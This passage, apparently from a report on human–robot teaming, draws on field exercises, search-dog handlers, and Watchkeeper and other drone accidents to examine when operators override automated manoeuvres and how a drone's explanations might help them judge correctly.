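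| Results of continuing and returning | Players decided faster when they saw the results of each route (Luebbers and colleagues) |
| Map that stays still | Automatic zooming disrupted pilots' view of the mission (Xu and colleagues) |

Some of these links are stronger than others, and nobody has tested the whole message. The study of false sightings shows that people need help to catch a mistake, but it doesn't show that a close-up would have helped them. The comparison of results made players quicker in a game where the advice was good, so here it comes after the photograph and includes what the operator loses either way.

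The drone should send the message every time it leaves ground unsearched, even after a false alarm. If the A drone runs into mist at the same moment, its message can wait until the operator has dealt with this one.

If the photograph shows orange plastic and rope, the operator can press "Return to Sector B" within about three seconds, by which time the drone has flown 30 metres. If it shows only a dark blur, she can open the live video and let the drone fly closer, since the A drone can cover the rest of the sector.

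## Evidence from field exercises and accidents

The suggested message for the B drone is based mainly on experiments with students, online volunteers and simulated missions. Rescue workers and military crews also take control from real robots, but it is harder to establish why and whether an explanation would have changed their minds.

### Firefighters in a tunnel

NIFTi, a European Union project, worked with fire services from Dortmund and Italy to develop ground robots and small drones for disaster sites. In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe three exercises the project held in 2011.

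In January, firefighters drove a ground robot by remote control around crashed cars in a large garage. They spent about half their time steering and about a third of the rest looking for a way through. Partly for this reason, the researchers gave the robot more autonomy, hoping to free its pilot to look around.

In July, the robots were again under full remote control while the researchers studied how the people in the team talked to each other. Team members already told each other what they intended to do. The ground robot's operator would announce the next move, such as looking under a staircase, and the drone's pilot flew to each point for a stated purpose. A robot that explains itself by voice would add to radio traffic, which was already overloaded in stressful missions without a clear protocol, where some team members got orders from several people at once.

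The December exercise took place in a 25-by-10-metre area of a real tunnel, filled with smoke, debris and wrecked vehicles. A mission commander and the ground robot's pilot worked from a command post, while a drone pilot worked on site. The ground robot's pilots were Italian firefighters with minimal experience of robots and 45 minutes of training. They had 40 minutes to assess the accident. The robot could find its own way to a chosen point and report whether an action was possible and when it was starting one.

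All the firefighters began by giving the robot a high degree of autonomy, then took back control about five metres into the tunnel, where the path became harder and many more objects came into view. They did this by steering by hand or giving short spoken commands such as "go left".

The paper doesn't report the firefighters' own reasons. Kruijff and colleagues suggest that the autonomous navigation may have been too slow or unreliable, or that the firefighters may not have understood or trusted it. The firefighters often couldn't tell whether the robot had reached its goal, or why it was failing. In another version of the paper, Kruijff and colleagues add that the robot's actions too often failed or stopped partway without adequate feedback, and warn that it is too early to draw definite conclusions.

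If the robot couldn't cope with the rubble, the firefighters were sensible to take over, and an explanation would mainly have helped them do it sooner. They waited until the path became difficult, which gives this reading some support, because people who distrusted the robot from the start would probably have taken over earlier. Kruijff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an operator who is unclear about what to expect will keep control "no matter how capable the robot is". The exercise can't show how operators would treat a capable robot, because this one often failed.

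The firefighters were also rejecting the robot's autonomy in general, and the paper doesn't describe the robot departing from an agreed plan. The tunnel exercise shows how quickly responders may take over from a robot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of an unexplained change of plan.

### Search dogs that leave their area

Search dogs are a closer parallel to the B drone. Mott and Williams interviewed three volunteer dog handlers for *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search* to learn what mountain rescue teams might need from robots. A dog can smell things its handler can't, and the handler often has to persuade a distant command post to let the dog change the plan.

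On his first mission, a handler the paper calls David was working with a dog that wanted to leave the assigned area and climb the next peak. Two lost hikers were on that peak, but the command post insisted that the team stay where it was. David knew that conditions were good for the dog to pick up a scent, but he didn't argue. The hikers eventually got home on their own.

Another handler, Paul, did argue with the command post, telling it at about two in the morning that he was 98% confident his dog was following a missing woman up to the continental divide. Witnesses had last seen her going the opposite way. The command post didn't believe him and also ordered him back for safety reasons. The woman had gone up to the divide, and died before anyone found her.

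Paul had stated his intent and his confidence, but the command post still overrode him. It could not check the 98% figure, and the witnesses contradicted him. He might have done better to describe the conditions affecting the dog. The handlers know that dogs struggle on hot, dry days, when scent rises, and that a trail is easier to follow in cool night air. Mott and Williams recommend that robots likewise tell people how smoke, snow or poor light may be affecting their sensors. Describing the conditions might not have changed the decision, because the mountain could have been too dangerous for the team even if the dog was right about the trail.

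These accounts are the recollections of three people who trust their dogs. Paul said there were "numerous cases" in which command posts had called handlers off a correct trail, but handlers may be less likely to remember the times when being called off kept them from following a false trail.

Paul also thought people at a command post would believe a robot in situations where they had doubted his dog. He had seen drones work well in demonstrations, but said that after about five real searches people might never want to use one again. If he is right, people could over-rely on a new robot at first and then stop using it.

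Search-dog handlers build trust through blind exercises, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the "missing" person is. A rescue team could test a drone the same way, and the operators would learn how often it leaves its sector and finds nothing.

### Surprises in the cockpit

Airline crews have long dealt with automation surprises, which Sarter, Woods and Billings described in 1997. These surprises often come from the automation's mode, a setting that changes how it responds to the same situation. An autopilot might hold a steady speed in one mode and a steady rate of climb in another, so a pilot who mistakes the mode will expect the wrong behaviour.

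The river operator has the same basic difficulty, but knowing the mode would help her less. A cockpit mode usually follows from something the crew has set, but the B drone turned because its camera picked up a shape in the branches, which she could not have learned about from the drone's settings.

Airline pilots sit inside the aircraft, train extensively on its automation, and can usually fly it by hand. The crew of a Watchkeeper, a British Army reconnaissance drone, cannot take over in the same way. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the onboard computer has full authority over the flight controls, and the crew can only send it commands from a ground station. They therefore rely on the computer to carry out any command that overrides it.

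### An engine cut during a go-around

A Watchkeeper crash in Wales is the clearest case of a crew stopping a manoeuvre that would have been safe. On 13 June 2018, the drone WK050 landed too far along the runway at West Wales Airport, and its computer failed to register the landing. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* describes what happened next, based on the official report. As the drone approached the end of the runway, its computer began an automatic go-around, abandoning the landing and powering up to climb away and try again. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree near a school.

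Forces News paraphrases the report as finding that the drone would have completed its go-around if the crew had taken control. But the report's wording, quoted by The Register and reproduced in the pilots' forum thread *Pilot error brought down the Armies Watchkeeper*, begins "Had no action been taken by the crew", which means the opposite. The quoted wording makes more sense, since the go-around was automatic and the pilot's action ended it.

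The Register described the crew as "seemingly" confused, but neither news account describes what the ground station displayed or explains why the pilot cut the engine. He may have mistaken the surge of power for a fault, in which case a clear "Going around" might have stopped him. Or he may have known that the drone was going around and thought the manoeuvre unsafe, in which case he would have needed to hear the consequences of cutting the engine.

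Telling the operator the computer's reason might have made things worse. The computer apparently abandoned the landing because it hadn't registered the touchdown, so an accurate explanation would have been "No touchdown detected". Anyone who had seen the drone land would have known the computer was mistaken, and might have been even keener to stop the drone. But with the drone already climbing and little runway left, letting it continue was the safer choice. An operator who correctly rejects a robot's reason can therefore still be wrong to override its action.

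A more useful message would have been "Going around. Engine needed to clear runway end." At 12 metres the pilot probably had only a few seconds, so the crew would have needed to hear this or learn it in training.

### Switching off the automatic abort

In an earlier Watchkeeper accident, the crew overrode a protection they turned out to need. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) summarises the inquiry into WK006, which crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015. Cloud was down to 100 feet above the ground, and the drone had automatically abandoned two landings. After talking to the officer who had authorised the flight, the crew switched on the master override, which prevented the computer from abandoning a third.

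The crash then followed in four steps:

1. Low cloud reflected the beams of both laser altimeters, which gave a height of less than a metre when the drone was about 325 feet up.
2. The computer registered a touchdown and then a bounce back into the air.
3. Normally, after a few seconds without touching the ground again, the computer would have gone around. With the override on, it continued the landing.
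4. A change in vertical acceleration led it to conclude that the drone was on the ground. It pushed the nose down to put weight on the front wheel, and the drone dived into the runway.

The inquiry found that flawed software logic was a cause of the accident. The crew had no obvious reason to expect the computer to misidentify cloud as a runway. The accident also shows how a mode can surprise people, because the same false bounce would have led to another go-around if the override had been off.

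The Register doesn't give the reason for the first two aborts. If false height readings caused them, a message such as "Laser height under 1 m, GPS height 100 m" could have shown the crew the conflict. But when the computer began using the laser readings, it didn't compare them with the height from GPS or air pressure, so it couldn't detect a conflict. A display showing the readings side by side might have let the crew find the error themselves.

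The Army operators at Boscombe Down also didn't know that the manufacturer, Thales, had applied limits on cloud at West Wales Airport since 2013, because Thales hadn't told them. Its documents described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft. Air Marshal Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, considered this separate from the software fault, but thought it had probably led operators to expect too much of the drone. A briefing before take-off could have corrected those expectations.

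Another Watchkeeper, WK031, had crashed in a similar way in 2014, also with the override on. Its crew wanted to land before a storm arrived. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that turbulence caused the computer to register a false touchdown, after which the drone nosedived. The landing system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed, and they learned of the accident only from a "crash" call on the control tower's radio frequency. The system's message matched what the computer had registered and gave the crew no hint that anything was wrong.

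Giving crews more messages would not necessarily help them. Janes, reporting on inquiries into two further Watchkeeper accidents in 2017, quotes criticism of the Ministry of Defence for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". An explanation would have to replace some of what crews must already read and remember.

### When people were right to step in

In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5 drone stopped as it circled before landing at Lydd Airport in Kent. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2*, a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how a pilot standing on the ground took control and landed it without damage. KentOnline's *Aircraft lost power in both engines as it came into land* reports that he noticed the problem because he couldn't hear the engines.

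The autopilot had detected an "ignition off" command, probably because of a data error on board. If the drone had explained itself, it might have reported "Engines off: ignition-off command received". As with WK031, the explanation would have accurately given the autopilot's reason, but the reason was mistaken. The crew could have checked it at once because they knew whether anyone had sent the command. The pilot's hearing provided a check that didn't depend on the drone's data. The river operator, a kilometre away, would neither hear the drone nor see it directly.

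A similar false signal had occurred during a ground test in Portugal six months earlier. If the crew knew about it, they would have had more reason to suspect a fault.

An experimental drone suffered a navigation fault over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025 and left the area its software should have kept it in. The AAIB reports that an emergency termination brought it down once it was confirmed to be over a safe area. The operator has since changed the software so that it can switch to other sources of navigation data, and has added a clear alert for the remote pilot. The alert could help a pilot recognise a faulty deviation sooner, though the AAIB doesn't suggest in its summary that a missing alert caused the fault.

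An override can also fail. In July 2019, the pilot of a prototype Alauda Airspeeder lost control during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reports that he activated a kill switch meant to end the flight immediately, but it had no effect and the aircraft climbed. An interface should therefore show straight away whether the robot has received and obeyed an override, so that the river operator knows if the drone keeps going after she presses "Return to Sector B".

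### Overrides that nobody investigates

These cases show that mistaken overrides happen, but not how often. Investigators usually become involved after a crash or a serious incident, and an override that prevents one may leave no public record. The table uses invented figures to show how much these missing records could distort estimates of how often overrides are mistaken.

| Overrides of automatic manoeuvres | Number | Share that leads to a published report | Published reports |
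|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 2% | 3 |
| Mistaken | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Only a quarter of these overrides were mistaken, but 10 of the 13 published reports are about mistaken ones. Someone who read all 13 would conclude that about 77% of overrides were mistakes.

In search and rescue, the distortion could be in the opposite direction, because a mistaken override may be recorded only in a flight log, whereas one during a landing can leave wreckage. If the river operator wrongly recalls the B drone, it returns undamaged and finishes its sector. Even if rescuers later find the man's body at the bend, they may not connect his death with a turn the drone made for less than a minute.

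Published reports can also omit technical details that researchers need to work out what the crew could have seen and how the software would have responded to a different command. The Ministry of Defence (2019) withheld some information when it released the WK050 report because disclosing technical details of a contractor's system would harm the contractor's commercial interests.

Confidential reporting reveals some less serious events. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026), from a British programme that collects safety reports, includes reports of a small drone hitting tree branches and of a cyclist colliding with a drone. It identifies human factors in automated flight plans as a common theme. But pilots decide which events are worth reporting, and many would probably not file a report if they intervened and nothing happened.

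Ground stations could keep a fuller record by logging every plan deviation, the message on the screen, the person's response, and whether the robot later proved right. This would capture good overrides as well as bad ones. It still wouldn't show what effect the explanations had, because crews might receive more of them on easier missions or from better drones.

None of the accidents has a comparison crew that faced the same manoeuvre but received a good explanation. Researchers could make that comparison with working crews in a simulator, using a go-around like WK050's. Half the crews would hear "Going around" and an explanation of what would happen if they cut the engine, and the other half would hear nothing. In some runs the drone would climb towards an obstacle, so that cutting the engine would be the right decision.
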